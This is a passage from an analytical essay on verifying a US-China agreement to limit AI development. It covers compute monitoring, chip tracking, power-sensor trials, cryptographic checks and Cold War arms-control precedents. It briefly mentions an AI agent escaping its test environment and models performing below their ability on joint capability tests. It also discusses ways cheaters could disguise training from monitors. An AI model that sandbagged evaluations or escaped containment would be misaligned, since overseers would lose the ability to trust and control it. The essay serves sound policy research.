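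That article includes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review leaves little doubt that distillation is widespread. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

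The documents cannot show how much of China's progress came from distillation. They record what researchers were willing to publish, and a few thousand examples can transfer a skill but not all of a leading model's knowledge. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides had an interest in their answer, since American officials would like to think that China depends on American breakthroughs and Chinese developers would like credit for their own.

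Similarity between a Chinese model and an American one does not prove that the Chinese developer copied the American model. Both may have learned from the same web pages, or the American model may have been built on a Chinese one. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

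The evidence on chips has the same limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, Newsweek reported. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia has a strong incentive to play the problem down. But it doesn't show how many chips reached China, who bought them, or whether they were used to train a model that surprised Washington, since most could be used to answer customers' questions instead.

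### Punishing the wrong cause

A threat deters a secret run only if the run makes punishment more likely. Under the standard payoffs, a defector must face at least a 5 per cent chance of punishment each month. Suppose the only sign of a secret run is an unexplained gain in capability, which Washington notices in 10 per cent of months. Washington then has to trace the gain to the secret run at least 53 per cent of the time. If it mistakenly blames distillation and blocks some accounts, the defector loses almost nothing. At T = 15, the required chance of punishment rises to 32 per cent each month. Even if Washington noticed a gain in 40 per cent of months, it would need to identify the cause correctly 79 per cent of the time.

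Washington could avoid having to determine the cause by ending its own restraint after any large Chinese gain. But if honest work produced such gains as often as cheating did, Beijing might as well cheat. Chinese developers would also have a reason to conceal their discoveries, and Washington would lose one of its best sources of information.

The wrong response can encourage the behaviour it was supposed to stop. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. The chip controls that Washington tightened in November make computing scarcer and so make distillation more attractive. That is counterproductive if distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as the American official believed. If smuggling is the main reason, blocking accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic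 will achieve little.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that governments would have more evidence than benchmark scores. If Washington asked how a Chinese developer had achieved a result, an honest developer could produce training records. DeepSeek's published figures let outsiders check that its account of V3 was at least arithmetically possible. If the agreement required such explanations, refusing to give one would be a recognisable breach.

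This would help most when a developer was willing to publish its methods anyway. A developer that had found a valuable shortcut would have to reveal it to competitors to show it had complied, and might prefer to remain under suspicion. Records could also be false, or accurately describe a lawful run but omit the secret one that came before it. An inspector trusted by both sides could examine the methods without passing them on, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on one.

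### Research that AI does itself

The causes discussed so far involve people who could reveal them, such as a researcher who changes jobs or a smuggler who gets caught. But a laboratory whose AI systems find better methods on their own can speed up without adding staff, buildings or undeclared chips.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

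The cause matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold only if AI is plausibly responsible. The company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it has already done so (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have sped up because it was late to adopt the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI used for its reasoning models. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced those models in 2024, and nobody credited that to AI doing the research, because the AI of the time wasn't good enough. Anthropic's trend changed by about as much a year or so later. Epoch AI's *Have AI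 Capabilities Accelerated?* supports the link between reasoning models and faster progress, since three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time those models arrived. Whether Anthropic adopted the method late is harder to check from outside. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its conclusion more weight.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development also differ widely. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineers are only some of the people involved, experiments still need compute, and better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. On this view, a shortage of chips would hold back even a laboratory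 with excellent AI researchers.

Google DeepMind's public statements about AI's role in its progress changed within weeks. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt, and the laboratory attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu was thinking of later models. A Chinese analyst who had based a forecast on the October statement would have had to redo it in December.

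Rivals could look for the acceleration itself. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. When progress had not accelerated, the method raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. It also relies on published scores, so it would miss acceleration at a laboratory that kept its best models private, and it cannot show why progress sped up.

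Such an acceleration would also make a compute ceiling outdated sooner. If AI researchers made two years of algorithmic progress in one, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 a year instead of six. Matching today's 10^26-operation model would take only 2.8 × 10^24 operations after 12 months, and negotiators who had planned to revise the ceiling every two years would be a year late.

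Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk teams have. This could settle some of the argument about what is driving the company's progress. To rely on the figures, Beijing would have to trust evaluators invited by an American company, and Washington would need comparable figures from Chinese laboratories.

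## Which observable signs could stand in for AI progress

Anthropic's figures would help because outsiders cannot measure AI progress directly. A rival government has to rely on observable proxies, such as chips, electricity use or staff. Some proxies measure the inputs to AI development, some show how a developer uses those inputs, and others show what its models can do. A government choosing among them would want to know what each one shows, how late it shows it, how often it misses a violation or misleads, and how much access it requires.

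Researchers have measured very few of these error rates, so words such as "often" in the tables below are judgements.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

| Input | What it shows | How late | What it misses | How it misleads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How much computing a country could have | Months before anyone uses the chips | Smuggled chips; chips sold before tracking began | Seldom about numbers, often about purpose | Sales records, inspectors in factories |
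| Data-centre construction | Where large sites are and roughly how big | Months before training starts | Most sites below about 10 megawatts | Sometimes: a building may stand half empty | None |
| Electricity and heat | That a large site is running | Days to a month | Small sites | Often: other industries also draw steady power | Grid records or infrared satellite images |

New chips are the easiest input to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre and halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

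Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the sites of only 15 per cent. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with access to sales records could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. If one government held most of them, it would have enough for the covert project in *AI 2040*.

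A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, whereas video inspection of data centres is better established but more invasive to set up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the timing does not show where the chip is if someone has extracted the secret key that identifies it.

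A country can monitor its rival's data centres by satellite without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that construction in Memphis and elsewhere did not always match what companies had announced. But the cooling equipment that makes large sites recognisable is less distinctive at small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling towers that look out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. Their evidence is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed every smaller one.

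On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,000 would take almost eight years. Satellites can therefore find most sites that could quickly exceed a ceiling at that level, unless the owner has hidden them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records have the same problem of scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between about 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. A data centre that draws a hundredth of that power is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

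### What the chips and the staff are doing

| Activity | What it shows | How late | What it misses | How it misleads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | What an operator says its chips did | Days to months | Anything the operator leaves out | Often, unless someone checks it | The operator's records |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and, with more access, what they run | Up to the time between visits | Work between visits; undeclared sites | Seldom | Entry to the site |
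| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know, including what the work was for | Unpredictable | Small or loyal teams | Sometimes: an insider may be mistaken or hold a grudge | A safe channel; consent for interviews |
| Movements of researchers | Who might have joined a secret project | Weeks to months | Staff who change tasks without changing employer | Often: people move for many reasons | Public profiles, ideally employment records |

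In compute accounting, an operator lists every job its chips ran, and inspectors verify the list because an unchecked declaration is weak evidence. They then calculate whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The remaining 1 per cent could perform about 10^24 operations a month. At that rate, reaching a ceiling of 10^26 operations would take about eight years, so 99 per cent accounting would be enough to enforce that ceiling. But the same gap would allow a run as large as MIRI's proposed limit every month.

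Inspections can begin as soon as governments grant access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes inspection as deployable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Stationing inspectors on site permanently would address the gaps between visits. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

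People can reveal what a machine was working on and why, and they can expose undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each member of a secret project independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each month, a project the size of the GPT-4 team would face a 25 per cent monthly chance of exposure, and one the size of the Gemini team 71 per cent. A project with 20 members would face only a 2 per cent chance, too low to deter cheating even under the standard payoffs.

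The 0.1 per cent figure is invented. A state could lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them, and an agreement could raise it by rewarding informants. Scher suggests following the example of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Interviews may catch people who would never volunteer information, because members of a group have to keep their accounts consistent, but lie detectors are too unreliable to be conclusive.

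Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. If several leading researchers stopped publishing at once, they might have joined a secret project or a company that publishes little. This proxy and the previous one lose value as AI takes over research, since a laboratory can then do more with a smaller staff.

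### What the models can do

| Capability | What it shows | How late | What it misses | How it misleads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published models | The least a developer can do | Weeks to months after training | Everything unreleased | Seldom about ability, often about its cause | None |
| Joint capability tests | What a submitted model can do | Days to weeks after submission | Withheld models; abilities the tests don't cover | Sometimes: a model may perform below its ability | Secure access to the model |
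| Incident reports | That a system did something unexpected | Hours to months | Whatever nobody noticed or admitted | Often: honest reporters look worse than silent ones | The developer's cooperation |

Capability measures are the only ones that reflect both better algorithms and extra computing. Joint tests would reveal more than published models do, because a developer could submit a model before releasing it. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the developer has submitted the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and designing tests that measure what matters. Confidential computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips, could help with the first two by running only code that both sides have approved and hiding the data from both. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a major state, and the science of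 testing is immature.

Scher lists tests for unexplained capability gains among the ways to monitor declared developers. Inspectors could compare a model's scores with those its declared compute and methods would normally produce. A large surplus would justify questions but wouldn't show what caused it. In Ho and colleagues' fitted model, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 to capability, while a year of better methods adds about 0.30. A secret run ten times the declared size would therefore look the same as methods about 16 months ahead of the field.

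Incident reports are the weakest of the three as a measure of progress. A report that an AI agent escaped its test environment shows that the agent could escape and perhaps that the developer's controls were poor. But the number of reports depends mostly on who is willing to make them. If Washington reported ten incidents and Beijing one, the difference might reflect safer Chinese systems, worse Chinese monitoring or a more cautious Chinese ministry. Reports would be more useful as a test of honesty, because if one side learned of an accident by other means, it could check whether the other side had reported it.

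| | Secret training runs | Better algorithms | Disputed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Can reveal a large undeclared site, but not forbidden work at a declared one | Cannot show them | Can show whether a developer had enough chips for a given explanation |
| **Activity** | Can reveal forbidden work at a declared site; insiders may also expose a hidden one | Code reviews and interviews can reveal them; power sensors cannot | Training records can show how a developer got its result |
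| **Capability** | Can give a hint after the run, if someone sees the model | Can show their effect | Cannot tell one cause from another |

Verifying a compute ceiling requires evidence about inputs and activity, and verifying a capability limit requires joint tests. Verifying a limit on automated research would depend mainly on information from people and records.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, a team led from RAND, break verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer has described its computing truthfully, that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules, that known data centres were not used for undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The team proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle perform all four tasks on its own, so the others remain if one fails.

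The first layer is a set of security features inside the AI chips that would record what each chip ran. These records could provide the most detailed evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and maker, and countries might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Two layers use separate devices that engineers could add to existing chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors could check whether it fitted the declared job. Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power draw, which inspectors could use to estimate how much computing the chips did. Trusted computers would then repeat random parts of the declared work to check whether the results were approximately the same.

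The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They could start with little preparation. They would also protect the technical layers, because an engineer who helped tamper with a sensor might later admit it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements because a determined state could get round them.

The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which suits rules about frontier training but leaves out small experiments. Off-chip devices also give imprecise estimates, so Baker and colleagues think they would work best while a small amount of undeclared computing is still harmless.

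Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to restrict chips without looking at the code they run. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, because text answers are small enough to send over the slow connection. It could not efficiently join a bigger training run, which would require exchanging much larger updates with outside chips. Like most of the scheme, this requires physical access to the data centre.

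### Checking secret data in a neutral data centre

The hardest political problem for inspectors is that the evidence they need contains trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military information. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a way to check this evidence without handing it over.

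The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data, like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, but anyone who later receives the data can compute the string again and see whether it matches. The check would work in four steps:

1. Equipment in an American or Chinese data centre computes fingerprints of the code, models and data it handles.
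2. The other side receives the fingerprints and later picks some of them.
3. The operator sends the matching data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the fingerprints match, check the data against the rules and release only the result.

Random checks can catch fairly small amounts of cheating. If 1 per cent of the records break the rules and inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. They must also be sure that the fingerprints cover everything, so Harack and colleagues want both sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

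Either confidential computing on existing chips or dedicated verification hardware in the network could produce the fingerprints. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of the data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would be harder to install. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines taps with random checks, repeated computation on several kinds of trusted machine, and memory wiping, which would help show that a chip held nothing undeclared.

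Harack and colleagues designed their scheme around deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites. They judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armies are unlikely to open mobile, secret equipment to detailed checks.

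### Plan A's licensed sites

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as described by Astral Codex Ten, would concentrate the chips before monitoring them. The United States and China would first tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Finally, each side would install monitoring equipment at the other's whitesites and send auditors to check that nobody had tampered with it.

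Developers could still train and sell models at these sites, up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. This makes the rule easier to accept than a complete halt, but it requires joint capability tests good enough to show when a model reaches the ceiling.

The two sides would have to find almost every chip. The plan's figure of 98.5 per cent is far above the 78 per cent that Epoch AI traced to an owner from public sources, so it depends on sellers disclosing their records and on China admitting auditors to its chipmakers. Whitesite monitoring would not cover the remaining 1.5 per cent, so the two governments would have to rely on intelligence and informants for those chips.

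According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The plan also lowers T, the gain from cheating, so a given chance of detection deters more. Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's new computers, or both could build in third countries, where each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory.

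### Prototypes in 2026

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one of the sensors that these schemes rely on. He clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering queries, then flagged anything different. Although Kimpson disguised training in five ways, the program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained it.

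Kimpson also hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary queries. The monitor found them all, usually within about three seconds. Two earlier trials in 2026 had used examples to teach programs to recognise training, with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. The programs' detection rates fell to between 43 and 88 per cent against some disguises they had not seen, although an additional test in one trial raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness because it doesn't need examples of cheating.

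The result is impressive but far from ready for verifying a treaty. Kimpson used a tiny model on one chip, and the hypothetical cheater did not adapt to the monitor. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can catch some of these failures, but not all, by testing the monitor on known training.

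The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, but nobody has tried this at scale.

Larger trials have begun. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, so they are the builders' own account.

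| Tool | State in late 2026 | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Established in other fields | Ready once governments grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Established in other fields | Little preparation |
| Power sensors and network taps | Trials on a chip or a rack | Several months of focused work to about two years |
| Monitoring equipment for whitesites | Parts in development | One to two years |
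| Fingerprints and a neutral data centre as a full system | Designs, with no public example in operation | Up to five years of serious effort |
| New security features inside chips | Some confidential computing | Several years, then time to replace old chips |

These times assume money and political support that the field has mostly lacked. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, but the hardware trials of 2026 were still small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop, calls the field "still tiny" and short of talent and funding. Participants were still discussing when and how to involve Chinese researchers, even though Beijing would have to trust the same equipment.

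In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Even if both governments started preparing now, they would probably have to rely on visits, informants and satellites for the first year or two.

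### If visible inputs stop tracking capability

Most of these schemes start with chips, but better algorithms may make chips a poor guide to AI progress. If methods improve sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten about every 15 months. A model that now needs a site large enough to recognise in satellite images could, in little more than a year, be trained in a building that looks like a hotel, and a year or so after that in a shipping container.

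Research can require even fewer chips. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Astral Codex Ten accepts that Plan A would become impossible once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding a few such computers.

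Scher's main reply is that an idea matters only if it works at full scale. Developers report that many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a larger, more visible test. This reply is weaker during a complete halt, when a covert project has a fixed target to reach.

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a narrower defence. Inspectors who already watch every chip at a declared site can keep doing so however little computing a violation takes, although at greater cost. The search for hidden sites fails as that amount falls. An agreement that registered nearly all chips while dangerous training still required many of them would therefore last longer than one that relied on finding them later. Plan A is also designed to keep most progress coming from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, though the governments would have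 to resist the cheaper gains from new methods.

These replies show that chip monitoring can work for a time, perhaps several years if governments start early, but not that it can work indefinitely. As inputs become less informative about AI progress, an agreement would have to rely more on joint tests and human sources, while automation is reducing the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing.

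### Combining weak signs

Several weak proxies can together deter cheating if each can detect the same violation. Suppose chip records, satellite images and informants each have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so together they detect it about 49 per cent of the time. At T = 15, deterrence requires a rate of 32 per cent, which the three reach together but none reaches alone.

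They catch less if the same thing defeats them all. In the table, each sign still catches 20 per cent of violations on average.

| How the three signs fail | Violations caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently | 49% |
| Half of violations are invisible to all three | 39% |
| Three-quarters are invisible to all three | 25% |
| Always together | 20% |

The 39 per cent in the second row looks sufficient only if the invisible half of projects can be detected later, because even under the standard payoffs deterrence fails once about 47 per cent of projects can hide permanently. Governments should therefore choose signs with different weaknesses, such as customs records and informants, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. Satellites and electricity records both miss small sites, and whistleblower programmes and interviews both work poorly when a team is loyal.

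More signs also bring more false alarms. If the governments ended their agreement whenever any one of the three signs appeared, they could deter cheating at T = 15 only if each sign gave a false alarm less often than about once in ten years. None of the signs is likely to be that reliable. Requiring two signs before ending the agreement would remove most false alarms, but the pair would catch only about 10 per cent of violations a month.

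Weak signs are better used to decide when to inspect. Suppose each of the three signs raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest months, and any alarm leads to an inspection. Inspectors confirm 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of false alarms. The two governments would then catch 39 per cent of violations a month and wrongly accuse an honest country about once in 58 years. An honest country would have to admit inspectors about every seven months, and at T = 15 the inspectors would have to reach a verdict within about two weeks of the alarm.

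## Why states resist being observed, and what arms control shows

Inspectors sent to check a country's chips would probably learn more than whether it was keeping to the limit. They might also discover how a laboratory trains its models or which building does the army's computing. Without that risk, an honest country might happily admit them every seven months. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to limits on weapons is that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much to be safe.

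### The argument step by step

Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that arms races are wasteful. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Two rivals could settle their disputes on the terms an arms race would eventually produce, and save the cost of the race.

Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to make arms control deals. A state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect it. If inspections did nothing except reveal whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

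Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting government would rather break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access would deter cheating and still be safe to grant. If satellites and spies are enough to deter cheating, the two states need no inspectors and avoid this tradeoff.

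With the payoffs used earlier and a monthly δ of 0.95, a government that wrecks the agreement loses 2 points a month from the next month on, a loss worth 38 points today. Suppose that access good enough to catch every violation would also give the inspecting government secrets worth 100 points, and that with weaker access the value of the secrets falls in proportion to the chance of detection. The inspecting government will keep the agreement only while the secrets are worth 38 points or less, so the other side can safely allow a monthly chance of detection of at most 38 per cent.

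| Value of the secrets that full access would reveal | Highest safe chance of detection | Deal at T = 5 (needs 5%) | Deal at T = 15 (needs 32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | No limit | Possible | Possible |
| 100 points | 38% | Possible | Just possible |
| 200 points | 19% | Possible | Impossible |
| 1,000 points | 4% | Impossible | Impossible |

Stealing secrets quietly while staying in the agreement would be more tempting still, so the real limits would be tighter.

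Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can make its arming as visible as it likes, which may not be true of AI. Inspectors could watch every declared chip and still miss research on a handful of undeclared ones, so an agreement could fail even between governments with no secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of inspectors as trivial, whereas in Gan's model that cost partly determines how long an agreement lasts.

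### Iraq's palaces and Britain's cupboard

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the trade-off between transparency and security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security service that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, who lived in palaces large enough to hide such work. In captured recordings, Iraqi leaders discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

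The recordings are strong evidence of Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided war. This claim is harder to accept, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for his disarmament.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed them because they would have revealed its low military stocks, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, might then have stopped believing in it.

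These arms races and the Cold War together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share shows that Coe and Vaynman chose important cases, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending inspections could have saved.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

The risk a state takes by allowing inspection depends on which other secrets it keeps at the site. An AI data centre may hold many, because the same kind of chips in one building can be used to serve customers, run experiments and do military work.

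Theft is a bigger worry with AI than it was with missiles. A Soviet inspector who saw an American missile still had to build one, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. An AI inspector could also remember a valuable training method, since some take only a few sentences to explain.

Inspections could also help a government plan the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Satellites already show where the big data centres are, but an inspector could find out which of them the armed forces use and where the power and cooling equipment is most exposed.

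States can also keep weaknesses secret, as Britain did. A Chinese laboratory might not want Washington to know how few advanced chips it has, or that some of them were smuggled, because Washington could use the information to tighten export controls.

Engineers reply that a check can reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for this purpose. Arms inspectors have already done something similar under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. They counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, reported in 1998 that no one had ever substantiated a leak of the information it collects.

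Such methods reduce the value of what leaks without reducing the chance of detection, so they can make an impossible deal in the table possible. They work best at declared sites. To confirm that a country has no hidden data centres, inspectors might have to visit a military base at short notice, and the host cannot cover a whole base.

### Four Cold War treaties

| Treaty | What the other side saw | How late | What it did |
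|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972): limits on missile launchers | Silos and submarines, by satellite | Usually during construction | Kept to the limits and took disputes to a joint commission |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | A forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, by satellite | In 1983, before it could operate; Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 | Protested, but stayed in the treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A suspicious anthrax outbreak in 1979; the full programme only through a defector in 1989 | About 15 years | Protested in 1980 and pressed Moscow privately from 1990 |
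| INF Treaty (1987): ban on intermediate-range missiles | Missiles leaving a factory, by inspectors on site | At once | Carried out its own side of the ban |

SALT I succeeded where a similar proposal had failed. In 1964 the United States suggested freezing missile numbers and sending inspectors to check. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they would want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. By 1972 satellites could count silos, so SALT I did not need inspectors. The negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see launchers, and each side promised not to hide them.

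The limit covered launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands of warheads to their arsenals without breaking the limit. A compute ceiling has the same weakness, because better methods let a developer get more capability from each permitted operation.

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows how long a dispute can last after the evidence is available. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. This one stood far inside Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. American members of Congress visited the site in 1987, and Washington warned that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until Moscow gave way on the radar. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in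 September 1989. A month later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

Washington could argue for six years over one unfinished radar because the radar threatened little by itself. In Gan's main example, a country has at most 12 months to discover an AI breakout and respond to it. An argument over what a visible data centre was for could easily take longer.

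The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not rebuild them in response, so the Soviet Union never faced the punishment that tit-for-tat prescribes.

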